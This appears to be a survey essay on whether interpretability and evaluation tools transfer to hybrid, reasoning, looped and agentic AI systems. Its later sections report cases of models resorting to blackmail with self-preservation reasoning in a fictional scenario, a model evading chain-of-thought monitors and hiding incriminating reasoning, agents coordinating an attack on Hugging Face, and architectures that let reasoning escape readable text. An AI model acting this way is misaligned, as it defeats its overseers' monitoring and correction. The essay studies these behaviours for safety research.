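In a transformer, researchers apply ROME to the last matrix of a feed-forward layer. Mamba has no feed-forward layers, so Sharma and colleagues tried editing three matrices in every layer, using 2,000 invented facts, such as Emmanuel Macron being the president of England. All three worked over a range of early and middle layers. The matrix that writes the block's output to the residual stream worked best, and the one that controls the gate was unreliable in some middle layers. ROME's mathematics didn't change, but someone had to find out which matrices to edit before others could use it on Mamba.

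A third test measured how simply each model retrieves a fact by replacing the model's own computation with an affine map fitted on five examples. The map gave the right answer more than half the time for 10 of 26 kinds of fact in Mamba and 11 in Pythia.

### Information one token late

Attention knock-out was the tool that carried over worst to Mamba. In a transformer, a researcher can block information from passing directly from one token to another by setting an attention weight to zero. Sharma and colleagues couldn't find a clean way to do this in Mamba, because the convolution and a nonlinear function mix neighbouring tokens before the state stores them. Instead, they replaced a token's input with an average, which cut that token off from all later tokens at once. The results resembled those from transformers, but the researchers couldn't tell how much information went directly to the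 end of the prompt and how much went through the tokens in between.

Hidden attention gives a coefficient for each pair of positions, and setting one to zero would cut that link in the recurrence. But the convolution would already have copied part of the earlier token into the positions after it.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found a clear case of this in the name-completion task. The convolution in layer 39 moved each name forward by one position, so in "Isaac, Lucas and Lauren" the state stored "Isaac" at the comma. A researcher who followed the usual practice of looking for a name at its own position in the state would have missed it. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso looked one position later, where they subtracted the average activation for the stored name and added the average for a different name. This changed the model's answer as intended more than 95 percent of the time. They don't know why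 the shift occurs.

Wang and colleagues found the same one-position shift in the induction circuits of their smaller Mamba model. Induction circuits continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Apart from the shift, the circuits had the same structure as those in transformers. Researchers can easily correct for the shift, but they have to notice it first.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also used automatic tools to search for the circuit. When they reduced Mamba to the connections the tools selected, it still got 88 percent of new prompts right, compared with about 96 percent for the full model. For this, they needed hooks for parts that transformers don't have, such as the convolution and the state.

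### WriteSAE

An SAE on the residual stream finds directions in a vector. A Gated DeltaNet layer also has a memory, to which each token adds a matrix. Researchers know little about what these memories contain. Barez and colleagues write that earlier work on transformers didn't address how recurrent states store and update information.

Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, redesigned the SAE for this purpose. The preprint, which has a single author, replaces the SAE's vectors with "atoms" that have the same form as the layer's own updates, a column vector times a row vector:

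$$\text{model's update: } \beta_t\,k_t v_t^{\top} \qquad\qquad \text{atom: } c\;a\,b^{\top}$$

Here a and b are learned, and c is how strongly the atom is active. For a 128 by 128 memory, such an atom needs 256 numbers, while an unrestricted matrix would need 16,384.

Because the shapes match, Young could test an atom by substituting it for the model's update at a position where the atom was active, then letting the model continue. He measured how far the model's final prediction moved from the original using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. For comparison, he deleted the update without replacing it, or inserted a random atom.

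In Qwen3.5-0.8B, the learned atom did less damage than deletion at 92.4 percent of 4,851 positions, taken from one head in each of three layers. The average across all active heads in one of those layers was 89.3 percent. Mamba-2-370M's updates have a different form, and atoms designed to match that form did better than deletion at 88 percent of 2,500 positions.

However, doing better than deletion is a low bar. In layer 9, the median divergence was 0.40 with the atom, well below the 1.09 with deletion. In layer 1, it was 2.07 with the atom and 2.82 with deletion, so most of the damage remained.

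The same recipe failed on Qwen3.5-4B. In the head that Young tested, atoms did better than deletion at only 48 percent of 600 positions, no better than chance. This SAE reconstructed the memory more accurately than the one for the smaller model, so a lack of training doesn't explain the failure. Young suggests that training an SAE to reconstruct the whole memory doesn't guarantee atoms that can replace single updates, and that larger models may need a different training objective. Until someone shows that such an objective works, the tool's success on two small models is weak evidence that it can work on larger ones.

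It is also unclear how much of the redesign was necessary, because an ordinary SAE with one extra step did about as well as WriteSAE in Qwen3.5-0.8B, the model behind the headline result. Young trained the ordinary SAE on the memory as one long vector, then used standard linear algebra to reduce each feature to the closest matrix of the right form. In layer 9 of Qwen3.5-0.8B, this did better than deletion at 91.36 percent of positions, compared with 91.25 percent for WriteSAE. WriteSAE did better in Mamba-2, with 83 percent against 76, and both were near chance in RWKV-7.

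The preprint also predicts how an edit to the memory changes the model's later output. If δS is the difference between the edited memory and the original, then the updates that later tokens add are treated as the same in both and cancel out, leaving:

$$\delta S_{t+1} = \alpha_{t+1}\,(I - \beta_{t+1} k_{t+1} k_{t+1}^{\top})\,\delta S_t$$

Young simplifies this by ignoring the erasing term. An edit's effect on a token's score is then the product of how much of the edit the forget gates have preserved, how well a later query matches the edit, and how strongly the returned value favours that token. For eight atoms in Qwen3.5-0.8B, this product accounted for a median of 98 percent of the variation in the measured effects. In a wider test with 2,000 edits, it predicted the direction of the effect correctly 85 percent of the time, but its estimates of the size correlated weakly with the measured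 values (0.16). It failed on Mamba-2 and Qwen3.5-4B.

The steering results need similar care. Young used the formula to choose an edit that should make the model produce a particular token, and applied it at three consecutive positions. For tokens the model had ranked between 100th and 1,000th, the share of continuations containing the token rose from 33 to 100 percent. But this was only one of four groups of 300 trials. Across all four, the share rose from 8.3 to 25 percent. These figures imply that the chosen token never appeared in the other 900 trials, with or without the edit.

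WriteSAE's atoms depend on the random seed even more than ordinary SAE features do. Fewer than 1 percent of them reappeared in a second training run under a strict similarity test. Qwen3.5's code overwrites the memory as it runs, so Young had to copy the memory before each experiment to keep one edit from affecting the next.

### Massive activations

Another way to judge how far knowledge of transformers carries over is to look for a known transformer regularity in these models. In most transformers, a handful of entries in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest, usually at the first token or a few others. Researchers call these entries massive activations and connect them to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. In an ordinary transformer, massive activations stay large through most of the middle layers.

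Su and colleagues found them in hybrids too, but in a different pattern. They tested five kinds of recurrent layer at two model sizes, with one softmax layer in every twelve. In nearly every case, the entries peaked just before a softmax layer and then shrank. With more softmax layers, they shrank less between peaks. In the larger Gated DeltaNet models, the entries between two peaks averaged 18 percent of the height of the lower peak when one layer in twelve used softmax, and 78 percent when one in three did.

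The same pattern appeared in 12 public models with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5, Kimi Linear and Nemotron-H. In models that Su and colleagues trained themselves, moving the softmax layer to a different depth moved the peak with it, which is good evidence that the layer's position determines where the peak forms. Accuracy also depends on the peaks. Setting only the four largest entries to zero before each softmax layer lowered average accuracy on a set of tests by 22 to 64 percent, depending on the model.

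So the regularity holds in hybrids, but a rule of thumb based on it may fail there. One such rule is to leave out activations with very large norms, as Kissane and colleagues did when they compared SAEs. A cutoff chosen at one middle layer of a transformer will probably suit the next layer, but in a hybrid with few softmax layers, a cutoff that removes the right tokens just before a softmax layer might miss them two layers later.

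### Diffusion language models

Hybrids change the transformer block but still generate text one token at a time. Diffusion language models can keep the block, but they start with a noisy or blank answer and improve many positions at once over a series of steps. Barez and colleagues point out that many interpretability studies measure behaviour by the predicted next token, for instance whether a model starts its reply to a harmful request with "yes" or "no". A diffusion model might settle on the tenth word before the first, so researchers would have to decide which position and step to measure before they could learn anything from a lens or a patch.

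## Models trained to reason at length

Training a model to reason at length does not change the transformer block, and the model still generates one token at a time, but it generates more tokens before it answers. To explain an answer, a researcher may have to account for thousands of tokens that the model sampled and then took as input.

### Sample, score, reinforce

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that teaches the company's models to write a long chain of thought, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Published methods such as GRPO do this in three steps:

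1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, choosing each token partly at random.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives the solution a reward r, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Training adjusts the weights so that the tokens in above-average solutions become more likely and those in below-average solutions less likely.

GRPO compares each solution with the others in its group:

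$$A = \frac{r - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{sd}(r)}$$

If two of eight solutions are correct, each correct one gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAEPO* that every token in a solution receives the same number, whether it is a decisive step or filler. The reward also depends only on the final answer, so it does not directly encourage clarity in the preceding text.

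Many of the reasoning models that researchers study are distilled models, which were never trained this way. Developers make them by training a smaller model to imitate text written by a reasoning-trained one. One example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, has the same architecture as the Qwen model it started from.

### Why one pass is not enough

Two of the best-known circuits in language models are the ones for induction and for name completion. In both cases the behaviour is one next token, so a researcher can trace it through one forward pass, a single trip through the model's layers. A reasoning model's answer a to a question q depends on every chain of thought c that it might write first:

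$$p(a \mid q) = \sum_{c} p(c \mid q)\;p(a \mid q, c)$$

Tracing the pass that produces the answer covers only the last factor, for one particular chain. It might correctly show that the model copied a number from the line above, but it wouldn't show how the number got there.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) argue that methods built for a single forward pass are too fine-grained for these models, and propose analyzing their reasoning sentence by sentence. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten difficult mathematics problems, each of which it solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect response to each problem, and these 20 responses averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

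### Measuring what a sentence does

Their main method needs no access to the model's internals. To test a sentence, Bogdan and colleagues let the model continue 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it. They discarded continuations that began with a sentence of similar meaning, and compared the final answers using KL divergence:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer} \mid S_i \text{ replaced by a different sentence})\;\|\;p(\text{answer} \mid S_i)\,\big]$$

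Sentences that set out a plan or express doubt about earlier work mattered more than sentences that recall facts or calculate. An older method gives the opposite ranking. It interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately, which makes calculations look most important. But a calculation may be almost inevitable once the model has chosen a plan, in which case its effect should be attributed to the plan.

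One of the problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began by multiplying five digits by four bits each, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three bits. A sentence that prompts the model to recheck the first digit could determine the answer, even if that sentence contains no arithmetic.

The method takes a lot of compute. Continuing 100 times from each sentence of an average response requires about 14,400 continuations and roughly 30 million tokens, although Bogdan and colleagues left out sentences after the answer had settled. Even with 100 continuations per sentence, the estimates are noisy. If half the continuations are correct, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the method can easily miss small effects.

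Bogdan and colleagues also used two methods that depend on attention. First, they averaged attention weights between pairs of sentences and found "receiver heads", which concentrate on a few earlier sentences, usually the planning, doubting and checking ones. Disabling these heads reduced accuracy more than disabling random heads. Second, they blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how much the predictions in each later sentence changed.

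The three methods agree only loosely. The average rank correlation with resampling was 0.22 for receiver-head scores and 0.20 for blocking. Some disagreement is expected, since blocking is meant to capture direct effects and resampling captures indirect ones too. Still, a researcher picking out the most important sentences would often choose different ones depending on the method.

The methods also differ in what could make them obsolete. Finding receiver heads requires softmax attention weights, which most layers of a hybrid model lack. Resampling requires only a model that can continue a partly written chain of thought, so it should work unchanged on a hybrid.

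### Sentences that come back

When a researcher removes a sentence from a model's reasoning, the model may express the same idea a few lines later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore resamples until the idea no longer reappears, and calls the number of attempts the sentence's resilience. It then measures the sentence's importance using only continuations in which the idea never returns.

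They applied this to four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-235B-A22B, in a fictional scenario where models sometimes resort to blackmail. For each model they took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail. Some contained statements that the model's own survival came first. These statements were the easiest to remove, taking about one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed the outcome (KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Planning sentences had a larger effect on the outcome. Someone who only read the chains might have concluded that self-preservation drove the decision.

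The finding about self-preservation is more convincing than the one about plans. In continuations that never mention a plan for blackmail, the model was likely already moving toward a different action, so selecting them probably exaggerates the effect of the planning sentence.

Macar and colleagues also tested edits meant to discourage blackmail. Sentences written by hand or taken from other chains of thought had average effects near zero. Sentences with the same meaning that the model produced at that point had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated blackmail. A fixed library of test sentences would therefore be a poor research tool. Researchers can reuse the procedure for generating the sentences, but they would have to rerun it for each new checkpoint.

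Resampling can also reveal an influence that the text never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, and selected 40 chains of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied the opening sentences of each chain into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The method works like activation patching, but with text in place of an internal value.

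### Using the base model's tools

Developers usually start reasoning training from an existing model, so a tool made for the earlier version might still work, as SAEs often do between base and chat models. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a steering vector for backtracking, in which a model abandons one approach and tries another. To make the vector, they ran the base model Llama-3.1-8B on text generated by its distilled reasoning version, averaged the base model's activations from shortly before the backtracking, and subtracted its overall average activation.

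Adding this base-model vector at layer 10 increased the reasoning model's backtracking about as much as adding a vector from the reasoning model's own activations. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.74. Neither made the base model backtrack. So the direction existed before reasoning training, but it triggered backtracking only in the trained model. This resembles the feature drift that Galichin and colleagues found in chat models.

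The same vector failed as a probe for backtracking. Activations pointed along it in much of the text, including where the model did not backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked when they did not. A tool can therefore transfer to reasoning models for steering and still be useless for detection. Ward and colleagues tested only one reasoning model and present the result as an existence proof.

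How long a base model's SAE lasts probably depends on the type of further training. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that steering a base model at 5 to 12 percent of tokens closed most of the performance gap between it and a version trained by reinforcement learning. Steering closed less of the gap for distilled models. The proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation can teach it new ones. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) is consistent with this explanation, since it used crosscoders to find reasoning features that exist only in the distilled models. If the explanation holds, a base model's SAE should last longer under reinforcement learning than under distillation.

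Zhao and colleagues relied on an SAE's lasting through reinforcement learning. They trained an SAE before the process began, froze it, and used its features to give different tokens different credit. A token earned more if its features resembled those in correct solutions to the same problem, and less if they resembled those in incorrect ones:

$$\text{score} = \rho\,(\text{similarity to correct} - \text{similarity to incorrect})$$

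Here ρ is smaller when correct and incorrect solutions are imbalanced. Adding the score to the usual GRPO credit raised average benchmark results across three base models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, by up to 6.63 percent in mathematics and 5.57 percent in code. The frozen SAE still carried useful information. But the method only uses it to compare tokens, so better accuracy doesn't show that each feature kept its meaning.

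Other researchers train new SAEs. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) describes two for the same layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, each with 65,536 features. One was trained on 108 million tokens with the reasoning included, and the other on 65 million tokens produced with the reasoning switched off.

### The chain of thought as infrastructure

Monitoring tools, often language models themselves, can search a model's chain of thought for signs that it is doing something its operators would not want. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, reading their chains of thought was one of the only ways to reconstruct what had happened, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said in an interview for *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026).

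A monitor doesn't depend on weights, hook names or any kind of attention layer, so it can move to a new model without porting, as long as the text it reads still contains the reasoning that matters. A company can change what that text contains without changing any software that the monitor uses.

In 2025, Tomek Korbak and many co-authors, including researchers at OpenAI, called this kind of monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity". They argued that the opportunity exists partly because of the transformer's architecture. Within a forward pass, information moves from lower layers to higher ones. Attention also carries it from earlier tokens to later ones, but never to a lower layer. Information can return to the lower layers only when the model writes a token, which then enters the bottom layer as input. A task that needs more consecutive steps than the layers allow therefore forces the model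 to write down some of its reasoning.

At Google DeepMind, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this into a number. Opaque serial depth is the longest sequence of basic operations, each depending on the one before, that a model can perform between two readable points. For Gemma 3 27B and a text of T tokens, they calculated an upper limit of

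$$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$$

At the model's maximum length, this comes to 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations. Other designs grow much faster, as their formulas show for a model with L layers and vectors of length D:

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows with |
|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | L × (log T + log D) |
| Model with recurrent layers | (L + T) × log D |
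| Model that reasons in vectors for C steps | C × L × (log T + log D) |
| Model with a lasting memory that people can't read | No limit from L, T or D |

The second row applies to hybrids, since a recurrent state passes through every token. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* finds that Kimi K3's linear-attention layers give it more depth per layer than standard transformers, and calls this somewhat concerning. It also gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro a high value, but attributes that to a flaw in the measure, because the long sequences in that model involve very little computation.

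These figures are upper bounds on what a model could do without writing, and don't measure what it does. A model doesn't have to write anything to do a task that fits within the limit. Readability also depends on training. Models learn to write by imitating people, which gives their words their ordinary meanings. Reinforcement learning also rewards them for whatever text leads to a right answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think imitation is still the stronger influence, but that much more reasoning training could change this. Opaque serial depth would not reflect such a change.

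### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from such adversarial tests. It also reports that it saw no evidence of hidden messages within ordinary text and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. However, the decline also appeared in standard evaluations. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card, which defines the decline as a decrease in how much incriminating information about misbehaviour the chain of thought contains. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*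 quotes the card as describing a "substantial decrease" across most output lengths.

OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought. Activation-based tools are an obvious candidate, so if chains of thought become less readable, interpretability software could become more valuable, even though it is harder to maintain.

Outsiders don't know why monitorability fell. Shortly before the release, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra runs some of its layers repeatedly. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear but says public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told critics that he expects monitoring to become harder for reasons that don't depend on changes in architecture.

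### Reasoning in internal vectors

A looped transformer sends a token's vector through the same group of layers several times before it writes anything:

$$h_{i+1} = F(h_i,\,e)$$

Here e is the output of the model's first layers, h is the vector that the loop updates, and F is the repeated group. Repeating F adds depth without adding parameters. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) notes that extra loops use no more memory, whereas extra written tokens enlarge the cache.

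Looping a model's layers does not itself remove the chain of thought. Raschka compares it to adding ordinary layers, since both add computation before the next token, and says a larger model, like a looped one, might need to write fewer steps. A 32-layer model that runs every layer twice has the same effective depth as a 64-layer model.

A more radical design skips the token and feeds the model's final vector back in as its next input, so that each step can carry more information. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 150,000 conveys at most about 17 bits. A vector as long as Kimi K3's, with 7,168 entries at 16 bits each, takes up about 115,000 bits, though a model could use only part of that. The drawback for monitoring is equally large, since 1,000 such steps in a model as deep as Gemma 3 27B would allow nearly 12 million consecutive operations without a readable word.

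Text-based tools miss any reasoning the model doesn't write down, but activation-based tools can still read its vectors, and looping may make those vectors easier to interpret. If developers train a model to stop after any number of loops, its vector must be ready to become a token after each one, which is what a logit lens requires. In the comments on *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, one commenter reports that Ouro-2.6B, a small looped model, predicted the same token after every loop in more than 95 percent of cases. A monitor could concentrate on the cases where the prediction changed. But this is an informal result, and another commenter warns that single-token readings are much less informative than a coherent chain of thought.

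Activation tools would still need some porting. A hook on a looped layer runs several times per token, so a library would have to record the loop number as well as the layer. Researchers would also have to check whether an SAE trained on the first loop works on the third. Only people with the weights can use these tools, so as reasoning moves from text into vectors, outsiders lose more than the company that built the model does.

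Leading laboratories have disclosed little about their use of such designs. According to Kahn, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said they had limited looping in Astra to keep its reasoning legible. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* puts Astra's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's, based on Pachocki's statement, and guesses that it uses three or four loops. Redwood Research finds a factor of two less reassuring, equating it with years of ordinary growth in depth.

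Even a small number of loops might not guarantee a small total depth. In some looped designs, early loops on a new token can read what late loops stored for previous tokens. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* argues that this lets information pass from late loops back to early ones without going through text, so the depth could keep growing over a whole response. It is not publicly known whether Astra shares its cache this way.

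## Agents built from models and surrounding software

A language model only produces text. An agent is a language model connected to software that acts on this text, for example by running code the model writes. Researchers call this software a scaffold or, less consistently, a harness. An agent's behavior depends on its model weights, instructions, tools, memory and permissions, and sometimes on other agents.

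Tools that examine weights and activations cover only the model. Tools that cover the whole agent analyze a record of what it read, wrote and did, so they depend much less on the model's architecture.

### The loop around the model

An agent works in a loop. At each step t, the scaffold builds a context c from the history h of the task so far, the model writes an action a, and the environment returns a result o:

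$$c_t = B(h_t), \qquad a_t \sim p_\theta(a \mid c_t), \qquad o_t = E(h_t, a_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t, o_t)$$

θ is the model's weights, B is the scaffold's rule for what the model reads, and E is the environment's response. Activation patching can help explain why the model wrote a particular action after reading the context c, but not why c contained what it did or what happened once the action ran.

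Reconstructing c can itself be difficult. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that its contents come from several sources. The benchmark supplies the task, the scaffold supplies the tools and stopping rules, and the model provider may add its own instructions.

An agent's permissions determine how much harm its mistakes can do. Kirgis and colleagues mention tests in which agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. Without permission to move money, the same model would only have suggested a wrong figure.

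### One research project, step by step

Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, examine an agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and had to produce a machine-learning paper. Its brief came from a finished but unpublished paper by human researchers. The agent had to find a way to detect when new data had changed enough to make a model's predictions less accurate, without knowing the right answers for those data. It then had to submit a manuscript it judged worthy of a conference. A human operator could help with operational problems over Telegram but didn't direct the research.

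The lead agent made 554 tool calls and started sub-agents 79 times. It received 57 messages from the operator and went through eight compactions, each replacing a long history with a summary. The table shows how much of such a run researchers could study if they had full access to the weights, which outsiders don't have for Claude.

| Step | Who or what carries it out | What a tool that inspects the model can see |
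|---|---|---|
| Supplying the brief, instructions and tools | Benchmark, scaffold and model provider | How the model processes the text, but not why it received that text |
| Choosing the next action | Model | The whole computation, one token at a time |
| Running code or changing a file | Environment | Nothing until a result returns as text |
| Giving work to a sub-agent | Model writes the instruction; scaffold starts the sub-agent | The writing of the instruction, and the sub-agent's work only if someone records its activations too |
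| Compacting the history | Usually a model writes the summary; scaffold removes the original | The writing of the summary, but not the scaffold's rule for when to compact |
| Answering a question about a technical problem | Human operator | Only how the model processes the answer |
| Judging the manuscript | Human or automated grader | Nothing, unless the grader is also a model that the researcher can inspect |

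Sub-agents generated 89 percent of the run's 13 million tokens, so a tool attached only to the lead agent would have missed about 11.6 million of them. Attaching it to every sub-agent would help, but the agents also exchanged work through shared files, and activations alone don't record which agent changed a file before another opened it. Pilditch and colleagues used the log to trace the order of these events.

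Studying a single model explains less of what happens when more agents are involved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents coordinated on a shared message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to noze's summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Explaining one model's activations could show how one agent responded to the messages it read, but not how the group came to act together.

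### The same weights in two scaffolds

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, gives the clearest measurement of how much a scaffold can affect a model's score. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is a set of turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested Astra on the same games with two scaffolds. Astra's best score was 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter.

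The main difference was what Astra could retain. With the Standard harness, it could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations. In the notation above, θ and E stayed the same while B changed.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the software around a model matters, using the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol as an example. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes about them, but had to interpret the game again each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

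When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted messages instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while using a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra also found a large effect.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
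| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. When the settings match, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The Provider Adapter runs also cost less, at $17,000 to $23,000 per effort setting, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the Standard harness.

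These results don't show how much of the gain came from keeping the reasoning and how much from compaction, because both changed together. They also don't show that scaffolds matter this much for every task. ARC-AGI-3 rewards learning over a long series of moves, so losing earlier reasoning is especially harmful. The effect would probably be smaller on a test with one short question per conversation.

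The comparison also suggests that weights matter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent with that harness, so changing the model added about 55 points, more than changing the harness did.

ARC Prize now reports both scores because the Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter tests a model with the memory features its developer built.

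### Software for studying the whole agent

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released an open-source platform called Inspect before the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*. Researchers use Inspect to run models and agents on sets of tasks, record what happens and score the results.

AISI later worked with Meridian Labs on Inspect Scout, which searches the transcripts of such runs. NIST, the US standards agency, also worked with the developers on Scout's features.

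UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* explains that the institute usually reports average pass rates, which can hide important differences between runs. For example, an agent may fail because it made a small typing error or because it deleted a branch of the code it was supposed to fix, but each counts as one failure.

Scores can also be wrong. Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. One of its measures, pass^5, counts a task only if the agent succeeds in all five attempts. If an agent succeeds 90 percent of the time, independently on each attempt, the chance of five successes is

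$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

Occasional faults in the test can therefore lower the score a lot. The logs contained mistakes by the simulated customer and tasks with ambiguous instructions. Kirgis and colleagues concluded that such faults made pass^5 understate the ability of leading agents by nearly 50 percent. Logs from other benchmarks showed problems that raised scores, such as agents finding the answers online.

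Few people can read the hundreds of pages of transcript from a long run, and a search function alone is not enough to review them. Transect, the package Pilditch and colleagues built on Scout, puts the whole run on one timeline. Some of its scanners extract recorded events, such as compactions and token counts. Others use language models to label what the agent was doing, with categories the researcher defines. A reviewer can check whether the agent changed direction after a compaction and click through to the original text.

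The Claude run's timeline of hundreds of actions showed a lot of operational work and manuscript writing but little sustained effort to come up with hypotheses.

### What these tools need to stay fixed

Inspect and Scout need text going into the model, text coming out, and a log of actions. Like a chain-of-thought monitor, they should therefore work on a transformer, a hybrid or a pure Mamba model without porting, and on closed models too.

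Log formats can still change. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* lists support for transcripts from Inspect, LangSmith, Claude Code and several other sources, and for importing custom ones. Someone has to write and maintain the import code for each source, much as TransformerLens contributors write adapters, but this code doesn't need to handle what happens inside the model.

Scanners that use a language model as a judge reintroduce some dependence on a specific checkpoint. A newer judge may label the same transcript differently, and Pilditch and colleagues warn that even rerunning the same judge can change the labels. Transect therefore keeps the original labels and records which model produced them. If a company withdraws that model, researchers can still inspect the old labels, but they can't apply the same judge to new runs. Judges can also agree on a wrong label, so someone has to check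 a sample by hand.

Transcript tools also share a monitor's main weakness, which is that they become less useful when less of the reasoning is available as text. With the Standard harness, Astra could keep information only by writing it in visible notes. It wrote entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which a person can follow with some effort. The Provider Adapter scored higher but preserved reasoning that ARC Prize could not read, so outside evaluators had less information about how the agent reached its decisions.

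Transcript software could still count actions or detect a deleted file without access to an agent's reasoning, but Kirgis and colleagues note that the agent's intentions often appear in that reasoning before it acts.

### The short life of FrontierMath Tier 4

Evaluation software can last much longer than the tests run on it. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of mathematics problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each author typically spent a few weeks on a piece of research and condensed the result into a question a computer could mark.

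When FrontierMath Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent and Epoch AI had declared the test saturated, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 量子位. Epoch had once written that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. The intermediate scores in the table come from the 量子位 article and two Epoch posts, *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

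| Model | Score on Tier 4 | Set of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | About 5% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | Corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

The first and last scores aren't strictly comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 12 of the original 50 problems were corrected and seven were removed in June 2026. If models could not have scored on any of those 19 problems as written, the highest possible score on the original set would have been 62 percent, and the launch score of 5 percent would have been about 8 percent of the 31 sound problems. The corrections therefore explain only some of the rise from solving almost none of the problems to solving almost all of them.

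OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original set, along with their solutions, which could have given its models an unfair advantage. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55 percent of the problems OpenAI couldn't see and 25 percent of those it could, whereas leaked answers would have produced the opposite pattern.

The software continued to work throughout this period, with some maintenance. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records upgrades to Inspect in December 2025 and January 2026. In November 2025, Epoch raised the token limit tenfold because models were increasingly running out, and retested a selection of recent models. Inspect is older than Tier 4, and Pilditch and colleagues were still building on Inspect in October 2026, after models had saturated Tier 4.

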